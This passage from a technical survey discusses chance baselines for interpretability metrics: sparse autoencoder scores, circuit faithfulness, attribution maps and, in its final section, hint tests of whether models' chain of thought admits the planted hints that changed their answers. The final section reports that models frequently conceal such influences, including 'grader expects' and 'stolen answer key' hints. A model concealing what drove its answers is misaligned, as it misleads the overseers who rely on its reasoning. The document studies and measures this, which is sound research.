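Features in the soft-frozen decoder can still learn a good deal about a concept, even though each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any given concept lying that close to one of the 73,728 starting points is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a direction can combine 0.8 parts of its random start with 0.6 parts of a perpendicular concept and stay within the limit. Its similarity with the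 concept is then 0.6, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

Raising the minimum similarity to 0.95 reduces the share of the direction that training can change from 0.6 to about 0.3. The probing score then fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, while explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69. Korznikov and colleagues reasonably take the small drops in probing and editing as a sign that these scores depend little on finding the right directions.

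The frozen encoder is the most relevant null for explanation scores because it fixes the firing patterns at random. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. Even if all of those had scored 1 and the rest 0.7, the average would be 0.79, well below the trained autoencoder's 0.90. The explanation score therefore distinguishes learned firing patterns from random ones, but it hardly distinguishes directions that can move freely in training from those kept near a random start.

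An edit that does nothing would score 0.5 on causal editing, because the score averages how often the chosen fact changes (0) and how often the other facts stay the same (1). In Llama 3 8B, one frozen autoencoder explained none of the variance and had a probing accuracy of exactly 0.50, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained version. At layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, all versions scored between 0.49 and 0.51. These figures are weak evidence about random dictionaries, because even the trained ones were barely better than an edit with no effect.

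### What strong nulls can reveal

A baseline that keeps the trained network and a trained encoder is hard to beat, so a small gap does not prove that the autoencoder learned nothing. The gap measures how much training the remaining part, the decoder, adds. Freezing the decoder reduced explained variance from 0.85 to 0.57 and the editing score from 0.72 to 0.55, but the probing score only from 0.72 to 0.69. So learned directions matter much more for reconstruction and editing than for finding one feature that correlates with a concept. Korznikov and colleagues point out that, among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

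Korznikov and colleagues' experiment with artificial data supports their doubts about reconstruction more directly. They generated activations from 3,200 known directions, some used much more often than others, and trained four types of autoencoder to recover them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, mostly the common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. They describe their work as a critique of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a rejection of the method.

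Nulls can also help researchers choose between scores. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained autoencoders for an image model with an untrained one and with random activations. Scores based on matching features to people's labels for the images dropped sharply for both nulls, while one existing score hardly changed. Chanin similarly used earlier stages of an autoencoder's training for comparison. Two SAEBench scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one.

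### Where to set zero

The general formula for chance correction gives very different readings of the trained autoencoder's explanation score of 0.90:

| Zero set at | Baseline score | Corrected score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.80 | Do the descriptions help to predict where features fire? |
| Frozen encoder | At most about 0.79 | At least 0.52 | Are learned firing patterns easier to describe than random ones? |
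| Partly frozen baseline from the summary | 0.87 | 0.23 | Does full training make features easier to describe than partial training does? |

The first reading assumes that the scorer cannot do better than a coin flip without the description. The third is very sensitive to small errors, because only 0.13 remains between the baseline and a perfect score. The corrected score would be 0.12 if the baseline were higher by 0.016, Chanin's threshold for noise, and 0.32 if it were lower by the same amount.

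### Rules that ignore the description

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) asked how high a simple rule could score without using the description or the text. One test used 1,001 stored fuzzing runs from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features and their descriptions. The runs covered 500 features of GPT-2 small, and each run typically had 20 passages on which the feature fires and five on which it doesn't.

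The software that builds these passages highlights tokens in two different ways:

- In an activating passage, it highlights every token on which the feature reaches at least 30% of its peak in that passage.
- In a non-activating passage, it highlights n tokens at random. To get n, it counts the tokens on which the feature fires at all in each activating passage, takes the average and rounds up.

Many tokens activate a feature only weakly, so n is usually larger than the number of highlighted tokens in an activating passage (3.6 versus 1.9 on average). In one run, every non-activating passage had two highlighted tokens and every activating passage had one.

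Chen's rule answers "yes" unless a passage has exactly n highlighted tokens. Its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that scored the same runs. Neuronpedia had not stored the highlights, so Chen reconstructed them with a version of its software. The reconstruction also matched the stored passage order in all 2,030 runs that Chen used.

This rule has an unfair advantage because it uses n, which a scorer doesn't know. Chen therefore tried a variant that answers "yes" if a passage has fewer highlighted tokens than the maximum across all passages in the run. It scored 0.905. Since Chen had designed the variant after seeing the data, he then tested it unchanged on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 against 0.844 for the language models. On 27 runs for Gemma 2 2B it scored 0.837 against 0.794, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.13 to 0.17,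 so it's unclear from those runs which was better.

Simulation scores have similar problems. Neuronpedia's passages for GPT-2 are 17 tokens long and centred on the token where the feature fires most strongly. A rule that predicts activity only on the middle token had an average correlation of 0.732 with the real activations, far above the nominal chance level of zero.

Another collection contains OpenAI's tests of 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, and its files list the five passages with the strongest activity first. A rule that marks every token in those five passages as active and all others as inactive had a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations, which used the descriptions. GPT-4 didn't have access to the order of the passages. The result shows that predictions can reach a fairly high correlation by identifying the right passages, even if they don't distinguish between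 the tokens within them. Chen recommends separately reporting how well predictions match within each passage.

### Whether scorers use these cues

A cue can be present in the data without a language model using it. Chen tested this for fuzzing by giving each non-activating passage the same highlighted positions as an activating one. The rule that counts highlights fell to 0.499, or chance. Llama 3.1 70B's score, which was 0.861 with the original highlights, changed by only 0.001, so it evidently didn't depend on the number of highlighted tokens.

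Gemini 2.0 Flash may also have used the highlighting of the middle token as a cue. It accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when that token was not highlighted. For Llama the difference was about 4 points, which could be noise. Passages without that highlight may be harder to judge for other reasons, but that would probably have caused a larger drop for Llama too.

With the counting rule's 0.969 as the chance level, the language models' 0.838 becomes (0.838 − 0.969) / (1 − 0.969) = −4.2. This negative value doesn't mean their judgements were worse than useless, because the rule used information that they apparently ignored. But a score of 0.838 on these passages isn't enough to establish that a description is good, since a scorer could do better without reading the description.

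### Shuffled descriptions

A more direct control gives the scorer a description of a different feature and keeps everything else the same. If the score stays high, it didn't come from the description. Chen ran this control on 49 features of GPT-2 small, using new test passages of up to 64 tokens. Each passage was cut at a random point, so the strongest activity could fall anywhere in it. A rule that always picks the middle token had a correlation of 0.003 on these passages.

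The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text. Its simulation score was 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. An open model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.194 and 0.019, respectively. So the descriptions contained information about when the features fire, and both models could use it.

A control without descriptions matters most when the scorer could have learned patterns in the test itself. Chen trained a small model to predict activity in Neuronpedia's passages. With descriptions, it scored 0.526 on new features. The same model trained without descriptions scored 0.438, or 83% of that. A reader who saw only the 0.526 might attribute most of it to the descriptions.

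Shuffling descriptions between features can show that a description is informative, but showing that a feature depends on training requires a comparison with a random network. For example, a feature of a random network that fires on "papers" would pass a shuffled-description test, because "the word 'papers'" predicts its activity and a description of another feature doesn't.

### What happens to rankings

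Researchers often use explanation scores to rank features or autoencoders, and a cue that raises every score equally wouldn't change the order. Chen ranked the 49 features by Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's centred passages and again by its scores on the new passages, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.73. The scores on the centred passages had a correlation of only 0.51 with the scores of the rule that picks the middle token. Chen had decided in advance to conclude that the cue harmed the ranking only if the second correlation was clearly higher than the first, so the result didn't meet that criterion.

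The test may have been too weak to detect harm. When Chen added an artificial cue to real passages, the test never detected a problem, but the cue hardly changed the ranking, so we can't tell how much reordering the test would miss. Chen therefore concludes only that the results don't show that published rankings are wrong. Rankings can be unreliable for other reasons. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that settings in the scoring pipeline affect scores more than the autoencoder's design does.

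Absolute scores are harder to compare than rankings. Jev averaged 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages and 0.331 on the new ones. In a separate experiment, Chen varied passage length and centring independently and found that shorter passages raised scores by 0.084, while centring made almost no difference. Two papers that use passages of different lengths can therefore report different scores for equally good descriptions.

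### Chen's reporting rule

Chen recommends publishing two numbers for each test: the scorer's result and the best result of any rule that ignores both the description and the text, on the same passages. Researchers should choose the set of rules in advance. The scorer's result counts as evidence about the description only if it meets two conditions:

1. With the real description, the scorer does better than the best rule.
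2. With a shuffled description, it does no better than the best rule.

Jev met both conditions on the new passages. Its correlation was 0.331 with real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, compared with 0.015 for the best rule that always picks the same position. The language models on Neuronpedia failed the first condition because the counting rule beat them.

The second condition is weak when the best rule scores high. If that rule scores 0.90, a scorer that gets 0.92 with real descriptions and 0.89 with shuffled ones would pass, although the right description added only 0.03. Also reporting the difference between the real and shuffled scores would make this visible. The first condition can also reject good descriptions, because a scorer has almost no room to improve on a rule that scores 0.969. The remedy is to rebuild the test, and Chen gives two ways to do so: cutting passages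 at random points, and highlighting tokens in non-activating passages the same way as in activating ones.

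## What should a circuit or an attribution map be compared with?

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers believe carries out a particular task. An attribution map ranks the parts of an input, such as the pixels of an image, by how much they matter to the output. Researchers test a circuit by switching off everything outside it, and a map by deleting the pixels it ranks highest. The score depends on what they put in place of the removed parts, and it means little unless they compare it with the score of an arbitrary circuit or map.

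### Normalised circuit faithfulness

The most studied circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. This is the task from the causal alignment example, where the model has to complete "Ben gave a pear to" with "Anna". The circuit's performance is the logit for "Anna" (the model's raw score for that word) minus the logit for "Ben". The components are attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which process each word separately. Edges are the connections between components.

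Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use the standard measure of how well a circuit reproduces the model's performance:

faithfulness = (circuit − everything removed) / (full model − everything removed)

Suppose the full model scores 3.0, the model with everything removed scores 0.5, and the circuit alone scores 2.5. The circuit's faithfulness is (2.5 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5) = 0.80. If a random circuit of the same size scores 2.0, its faithfulness is 0.60. With 0.60 as the chance level, the general formula gives a chance-corrected faithfulness of (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.50.

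Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some components make the right answer less likely. GPT-2's IOI circuit includes attention heads that do this, called negative movers. A circuit without them might score 3.5, for a faithfulness of 1.2. Faithfulness is negative if the circuit does worse than the model with everything removed.

If the aim is to reproduce what the model does, a faithfulness score above 1 is no better than a score of 1. MIB, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods (Mueller et al., 2025), therefore includes a measure of how far faithfulness is from 1. The distance is averaged over circuits of different sizes, so a perfect method would score 0.

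### What replaces the removed parts

A network can't run with a component missing, so researchers have to supply a replacement value:

| Replacement value | What it removes | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the component contributes | Can put the network in a state it never normally reaches |
| Mean over many prompts | Whatever differs between those prompts | Depends on which prompts are averaged |
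| Activations from another prompt | Whatever differs between the two prompts | Depends on the other prompt |

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the correct completion of every prompt is a name. If activations outside the circuit are replaced with their mean, they still carry the information that a name comes next. Replacing them with zeros removes that information, so the circuit has to supply it as well as determine which name is correct. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, conclude that the replacement value partly determines the task.

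They tested this on the IOI circuit, which had recovered 87% of the model's logit difference in the original work. This older measure divides the circuit's score by the full model's, without subtracting the score with everything removed. The original test replaced whole components with their mean activations, and only at the word positions outside the circuit. Replacing individual edges instead gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100% in the version closest to the original hypothesis. Scores were lower when the replacement activations came from another prompt instead of being means, and also when components were replaced at every position. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below zero.

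The order of averaging mattered too. Suppose the model scores 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit scores 2 on both. Averaging the scores first gives 2 / 2.5 = 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Small denominators make this discrepancy worse. Miller and colleagues also found that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

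The replacement value can even change which circuit is correct. Tracr compiles a simple program into a small network, so researchers know exactly how the network works. In one such network, an edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The correct circuit includes this edge if the replacement value is zero, which erases the positions, but not if the value comes from another input, which has the same positions. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on this network and a similar one. When Miller and colleagues used the same replacement value in the search as in defining the correct circuit, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

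*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found effects just as large in 75 circuits extracted from five Pythia language models. The circuits were for a copying task, in which a sequence of words repeats and the model has to supply the word that came next the first time. With activations from another prompt as the replacement value, the circuits' average accuracy was between 88% and 96% in the four larger models. With mean activations, it was between 14% and 68% across the five models, and with zeros it fell to near chance in the three largest. The search for the circuits had used activations from other prompts, so nothing in it favored keeping edges that carry the same information for every prompt.

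Scores also rise if the test keeps more than the circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the connections shared by circuits for different kinds of words, this looser method raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

### Which random circuit?

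A random circuit is a null baseline, and it can share more or less with the real one:

| Comparison | What it keeps | What a better score for the real circuit suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random edges | Number of edges | The edges aren't an arbitrary selection |
| Random connected paths | Number of edges, unbroken routes from input to output | These routes matter more than others |
| Edges with the highest scores on a cheap importance measure | Number of edges, a rough idea of what matters | The more expensive search was worthwhile |
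| Same search with shuffled answers | The trained network and the search method | The search found more than it could fit to arbitrary answers |
| Same search on a random network | Architecture and search method | The circuit depends on what the network learned |
| Circuit for a closely related condition | Network, search method and most of the task | The circuit is specific to its condition |

Random edges are the easiest baseline for a circuit to beat, because most of them don't join into a complete route through the network. If a random set contains 3% of the network's edges, the probability that it includes all three edges of a given three-edge route is 0.03³, or about 1 in 37,000. Using connected paths as the baseline avoids this problem.

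Neither of these accounts for the search, which picks one circuit from an enormous number of candidates. Like the best of many prompts, the chosen circuit will look good partly by luck. Testing it on new prompts helps. Arora and colleagues, for example, used 300 pairs of sentences to find each circuit and 40 others to test it. But even in a network that has learned nothing, a flexible search might find circuits that work on new prompts. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, exhaustive studies of toy networks found many incompatible explanations, even for random networks.

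Running the search on a random network requires a different score. A random network can't do the task, so it scores about the same intact as it does with everything removed, and the denominator of the faithfulness formula is close to zero. Researchers can instead measure how closely each circuit reproduces the outputs of the network it came from.

*When Circuits Are Too Broad* proposes further controls to check whether a circuit is specific to its task. The circuit's effect should survive irrelevant rewording and disappear on matched prompts where it shouldn't apply, and intervening on the circuit shouldn't damage the model's other abilities. A component that every task needs could pass all the comparisons with random edges and still fail these controls.

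### Tests on six published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests. Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs (between 40% and 60%).
- Independence: after the circuit is removed, the remaining network's scores should be unrelated to the full model's.
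- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should usually matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

A fourth test, sufficiency, compares the circuit with 100 random circuits made of connected paths. The circuit passes if it is more faithful than at least 96 of them, which is enough to conclude, at the 5% significance level, that it is more faithful than at least 90% of all such random circuits. Shi and colleagues repeated the test with random circuits of different sizes.

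They applied the tests to two circuits compiled with Tracr and four that researchers had found in trained models. The four were IOI, induction (continuing a repeated sequence), docstring (predicting the next variable name in a Python function's documentation) and greater-than (completing "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year).

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Inputs where it beats the full model | Beats random circuits with this share of the model's edges |
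|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass | Same performance | Not reported |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass | 3% | 30% |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear | 10% | 30% |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail | 24% | 90% |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail | 7% | 90% |

The docstring result is unclear because the main text reports a pass, but according to the appendix, fewer than half of the circuit's edges mattered significantly more than the random ones. About half of the edges in the greater-than circuit and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit could be removed without any loss of faithfulness.

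The equivalence test fails a circuit that is always slightly worse than the model, but passes one that scores far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the rest. Passing the independence test is also weak evidence, since a test with little data will often miss a real relationship. The induction circuit passed on only 40 sequences, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often their test misses such relationships.

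IOI and greater-than look better in the last column partly because their circuits are larger. A random circuit that contains the whole real circuit should do about as well as it does. If random circuits include each edge with a probability of 0.9, they contain all of a 10-edge circuit 35% of the time, so even a perfect 10-edge circuit couldn't beat 90% of them. They contain all of a 50-edge circuit only 0.5% of the time. The induction and docstring circuits are small and come from toy models. After comparing the results with the probability of containing the whole circuit, Shi and colleagues judged induction to be closer to the ideal than docstring.

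They also compared the damage from removing each circuit with the damage from removing a random circuit of the same size. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the network. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, this was no longer true of the docstring circuit.

For IOI and greater-than, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when the replacement values came from another prompt, but not when they were zeros. Replacing every activation with its value from another prompt gives the model's normal output for that prompt, whereas replacing only the circuit mixes signals from two prompts. Removing the entire model therefore doesn't always give the worst possible result, though the faithfulness formula uses it as the zero point.

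### When every circuit beats every random one

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of edges that did not have to contain a connected path. Every circuit beat all 100 of its random sets, so each has the lowest Monte Carlo p-value possible with 100 sets.

This result rules out very little, because the circuits in the largest model contain under 3% of its edges, and a random set of that size will rarely preserve the routes that copying needs. A second search method, which ranks edges by an estimate of their importance, provides a harder comparison. At the same circuit size, the main method recovered 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy in the four larger models. The second method recovered only 2% to 15%, which also suggests that random edges are too weak a comparison.

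Comparing circuits with random sets also couldn't answer the study's main question, which was whether models copy rare and common words in different ways. The 75 circuits came from four bands of word frequency and a mixed control condition, with three extractions each per model. Circuits from different bands had different edges, but this is evidence of specialisation only if they differ more than repeated extractions from the same band do. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined edges on average and two from different bands shared 36.6%, a statistically reliable but tiny difference.

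Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested what the band-specific edges do. They started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those found for only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band the edges came from and by 73 points on the others, while adding the same number of random edges raised it by one point. The comparison with random edges shows that the band-specific edges were useful, but they weren't specialised to their own band.

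As a positive control, the researchers trained small networks on an artificial task with two rules that relied on different components. The same tests detected a difference there, so they are less likely to have missed a large one in the copying task.

The circuits are less interchangeable on individual prompts than their accuracy suggests. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed in 78% to 93% of cases, but two accurate circuits would show most of that agreement by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands and near zero for circuits from the same band.

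### Two pathways that each suffice

Suppose a network has two separate pathways, A and B, and either is enough for full performance. The model scores 3.0 if at least one is intact and 0.5 if neither is. Researchers can apply the faithfulness formula to a circuit and to the network without that circuit. Arora and colleagues call the second result completeness, and ideally it is 0.

| Proposed circuit | Faithfulness | Completeness | Does it need all its edges? |
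|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| B | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | No |

All three circuits have perfect faithfulness. If a random circuit scores 0.60, the corrected score is (1 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 1 for each of them, and no other chance level would separate them. Removing A leaves performance unchanged, so A seems unnecessary. Removing both destroys performance, but the combined circuit isn't minimal because it could lose either half and still be perfectly faithful. No circuit in this network can pass every test of an ideal circuit.

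*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this problem overdetermination and describes it as deeper than false positives from random networks. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite two cases where it occurred. In one, backup attention heads took over after researchers disabled the important ones. In the other, a study of small networks trained on logical functions found many error-free circuits for the same network.

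Their own circuits were not fully independent, though. Some pairs shared as few as 21% of their edges and performed equally well, yet removing any one circuit cut the model's accuracy to 0.44% or less. A fully independent circuit should have kept working when another was removed, so the circuits probably share parts that the task needs.

Repeating the search helps to find those parts, but keeping only the edges that appear every time can leave a circuit that no longer works. In the largest model, edges common to all five conditions recovered 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, while edges found in at least three recovered almost all of it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition that used MIB, likewise found that combining methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked well. A stable circuit can still leave out a second pathway,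 and to find it researchers have to disable the first and see what takes over.

### Attribution maps and random weights

An attribution map can look convincing even if the method that made it doesn't use the model. The map for a photograph of a bird usually highlights the bird, but a method that traces the outlines in any photograph would too.

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced two checks for attribution maps. They progressively replaced a trained model's weights with random ones, and they trained a model on random labels so that it could learn nothing real about the classes. A map that describes what the model learned should change in both cases. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) explains that the checks exposed methods whose maps depended only on the input image.

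An attribution method that fails a randomisation check has a serious problem, but passing is only weak evidence that its maps are correct. A method that turned the model's weights into meaningless noise would also pass, because its map would change when the weights were randomised. The checks test whether a map depends on the model, so researchers need another test to find out whether it highlights the right pixels.

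### Deletion scores and their replacement values

The usual test of an attribution map is deletion. Researchers replace an image's pixels step by step, starting with the ones the map ranks highest, and average the model's score for its original answer over all the steps. A lower average is better, because removing the pixels that matter should make the score fall quickly. Insertion starts with an image made up entirely of replacement values and adds the original pixels back, highest-ranked first.

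Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50, an image classifier, using replacement values such as zero, the mean, noise and shuffled pixels. The methods' ranking by deletion score depended heavily on the replacement value.

They also prove that this happens in a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose two inputs have values of 1 and 5 and weights of 3 and 1. Setting each to zero changes the output by 3 and 5, so the second input matters more. Adding 0.5 to each changes the output by 1.5 and 0.5, so the first matters more. Replacement with zero therefore favours methods such as Gradient-Input, which multiplies an input's value by the output's sensitivity to it, while added noise favours Saliency, which uses the sensitivity alone. Each method ranks the inputs correctly for one kind of change, so which method scores better depends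 on the replacement value used in the test.

Insertion gave more stable rankings, but for a bad reason. About 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything the model normally sees, so methods scored well mostly by quickly making the image look normal again. Most of the deletion score came from more ordinary images.

Every existing replacement value that Picard and colleagues tested either removed information poorly or produced abnormal images. With most of them, the model confidently recognised some class even in an image made up only of replacement values. Their alternative, an artificial image designed to produce zero activations in the model's second-to-last layer, improved the trade-off but has to be made separately for each model.

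### Correcting deletion scores for chance

A deletion score also needs a chance level, which researchers can get by deleting pixels in random order with the same replacement value. Suppose the model's average probability for "bird" is 0.20 with a method's ranking and 0.45 with a random one, and the fully replaced image gets 0.05. If we treat 0.05 as the best possible average, the corrected score is (0.45 − 0.20) / (0.45 − 0.05) = 0.63. No method could reach 1, because most of the bird is still visible in the first steps.

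Correcting the scores this way doesn't change how methods rank on a given set of images, because they all share the same random-order score and best score. The rankings therefore depend on the replacement value as much as before. Another approach takes the score from deleting the least important pixels first and subtracts the score from deleting the most important first, so a random map averages zero. Its inventors hoped it would also make rankings consistent, but Picard and colleagues found that it didn't fully do so when they tested more methods and replacement values.

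Random order is also an easy null to beat. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a map that always highlights the centre of the image would probably beat random order without using the model or the image. An attribution method should at least do better than this fixed map.

Teams can choose from many other scores. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications on automatic tests of explanations and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. As with agreement coefficients, a team should choose its metric and replacement value before seeing results.

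## How is chance removed from tests of whether written reasoning is faithful?

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is faithful if it accurately shows how the model reached its answer. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they change the prompt or the reasoning and see whether the answer changes too. But a model may answer the same question differently even if nobody changes anything, so a fair test has to allow for this variation.

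### The hint test

The best-known test plants a hint. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) used six kinds in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, and Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, adapted them for 12 open-weight models. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong option, such as a sentence reporting that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
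3. If the answer has moved to the hinted option, count it as influenced by the hint.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. The raw faithfulness score is the share of influenced answers for which it does.

Step 3 counts every move to the hinted option as an effect of the hint, but some answers would have moved there by chance without it. Faithful reasoning need not mention a hint that made no difference, so counting these moves makes the model's reasoning look less faithful than it is.

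Moves to unhinted options give an estimate of how many answers move to the hinted option by chance. Suppose each question has n options. Among questions where the first answer wasn't the hinted option, let p be the share of answers that move to the hinted option and q the share that move to another unhinted option.

1. Apart from the original answer and the hinted option, there are n − 2 options. On average, each receives a share q / (n − 2) of the answers.
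2. If chance moves are equally likely to land on any option, the hinted option also receives q / (n − 2) by chance.
3. The share of moves to the hinted option that the hint caused is therefore (p − q / (n − 2)) / p, or 1 − q / ((n − 2)p).
4. If the reasoning never mentions the hint after a chance move, dividing the raw score by this share gives the rate of acknowledgement among answers that the hint really changed.

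The table works this out for a strong and a weak hint, each tested on 1,000 questions with four options.

| | Strong hint | Weak hint |
|---|---|---|
| Moves to the hinted option | 200 | 60 |
| Moves to the other two options | 100 | 100 |
| Moves to the hinted option expected by chance | 50 | 50 |
| Moves caused by the hint | 150 | 10 |
| Share caused by the hint | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Moves to the hinted option where the reasoning mentions the hint | 50 | 9 |
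| Raw score | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Corrected score | 0.33 | 0.90 |

The correction reverses the order of the two scores, but the 0.90 depends on an estimate of only ten answers. If 90 answers had moved to the other options instead of 100, the corrected score would be 0.60. With 110 it would be 1.8, which is impossible. A difference of ten moves is well within sampling noise for 1,000 questions, so the weak hint tells us almost nothing about faithfulness. (Other ratios with small denominators have the same problem.)

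The share caused by the hint serves the same purpose as R in OpenAI's intervention tests of monitorability, which use runs without the hint to estimate the chance level.

### When the correction fails

A model is rarely equally likely to pick each wrong option. When its first answer is right, choosing the hinted option at random from the wrong ones, as Young did, solves this problem because the differences between them average out. When its first answer is wrong, many chance moves will go to the right answer, which is never the hinted one, so the formula overestimates chance moves to the hinted option and makes the corrected score too high. If the hint instead points to the right answer, the formula will usually underestimate chance moves to that answer.

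The hint can also change how often the model moves to the other options. A strong hint may lower q by drawing answers away from those options, while a suspicious hint may raise q by making the model reconsider the whole question. A safer method is to run each question twice without a hint and count how often the answer moves to the option the hint would have named. This also works for questions with two options, where the formula divides by zero.

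The last assumption, that reasoning never mentions the hint after a chance move, is often false, since a model can discuss a hint without following it. If g is the rate of mentions after chance moves, then:

corrected score = (raw score − (1 − share) × g) / share

For the weak hint, the corrected score is 0.90 if g is zero, 0.40 if g is 0.10, and 0.15, the same as the raw score, if g is 0.15. Hinted runs in which the answer stayed the same give a rough estimate of g, although a model may be more likely to mention a hint when explaining why it rejected the hint.

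### Published rates

Young reports that Chen, Benton and colleagues found that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In Young's own test, which used 498 questions, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The overall acknowledgment rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model uses at a time explained only 7% of the variation in this rate between models.

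DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8%, almost twice its earlier rate. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Young's method doesn't correct for chance moves. One of the six hints gives a rough idea of how common they were, because it added no text and only reordered the options so that the target came first. The answer moved to the target in just 186 of 5,976 runs, or 3.1%. If we assume that each of the other hints would also have had 186 moves by chance, the rates become:

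| Hint | Moves to the hinted option | Share caused by the hint | Raw rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 0.71 | 35.5% | 50% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 0.91 | 53.9% | 59% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 0.88 | 69.9% | 80% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 0.93 | 77.7% | 83% |
| A stolen answer key has this answer | 3,232 | 0.94 | 79.4% | 84% |

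The correction raises the first hint's rate the most because that hint moved the fewest answers. The gap between the first hint and the last narrows from 44 points to 35, but the order of the five hints doesn't change, so chance moves probably explain only a small part of the differences between hints. The 186 is a crude estimate, since reordering options can itself change answers. The corrected rates also assume, again, that reasoning never mentions the hint after a chance move.

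### What counts as acknowledging a hint

The choice of classifier matters more than chance moves for some hints. In a companion paper, Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 influenced answers:

| Classifier | All hints | Professor hint | Metadata hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 74.4% | 96.8% | 59.8% |
| Keyword search, then three LLM judges for the remaining cases | 82.6% | 97.3% | 60.4% |
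| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.7% | 53.9% | 69.9% |

Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B, then works through the chemistry and says that this also leads to B. The keyword search counts this reasoning as faithful because it mentions the professor. Sonnet may not, because the reasoning presents the answer as based on the chemistry. Young calls these two standards mention and dependence, and considers both defensible. Mention may be enough for a team that wants to know whether a model conceals outside influences, but a team that wants to know what the answer was based on needs something closer to dependence.

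For the professor hint, Sonnet and the second classifier disagreed almost entirely because Sonnet was stricter. Sonnet rejected 883 answers that the second classifier accepted, and the reverse happened only twice. Kappa between them was only 0.06, but the second classifier called nearly every answer faithful. Given how often each used that label, they could have agreed on at most 56.7% of cases, and they agreed on 56.5%. Using 56.7% as the maximum in the general formula, as in the variant that Cohen considered, gives a score of 0.93.

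For the metadata hint, kappa is higher, at 0.36, but the variant gives only 0.46, because each classifier accepted many answers that the other rejected (151 and 297). Lowering one classifier's threshold wouldn't resolve disagreements in both directions.

The rankings also changed. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 models with the second classifier and seventh with Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Without human labels, the comparison can't show which ranking is more accurate.

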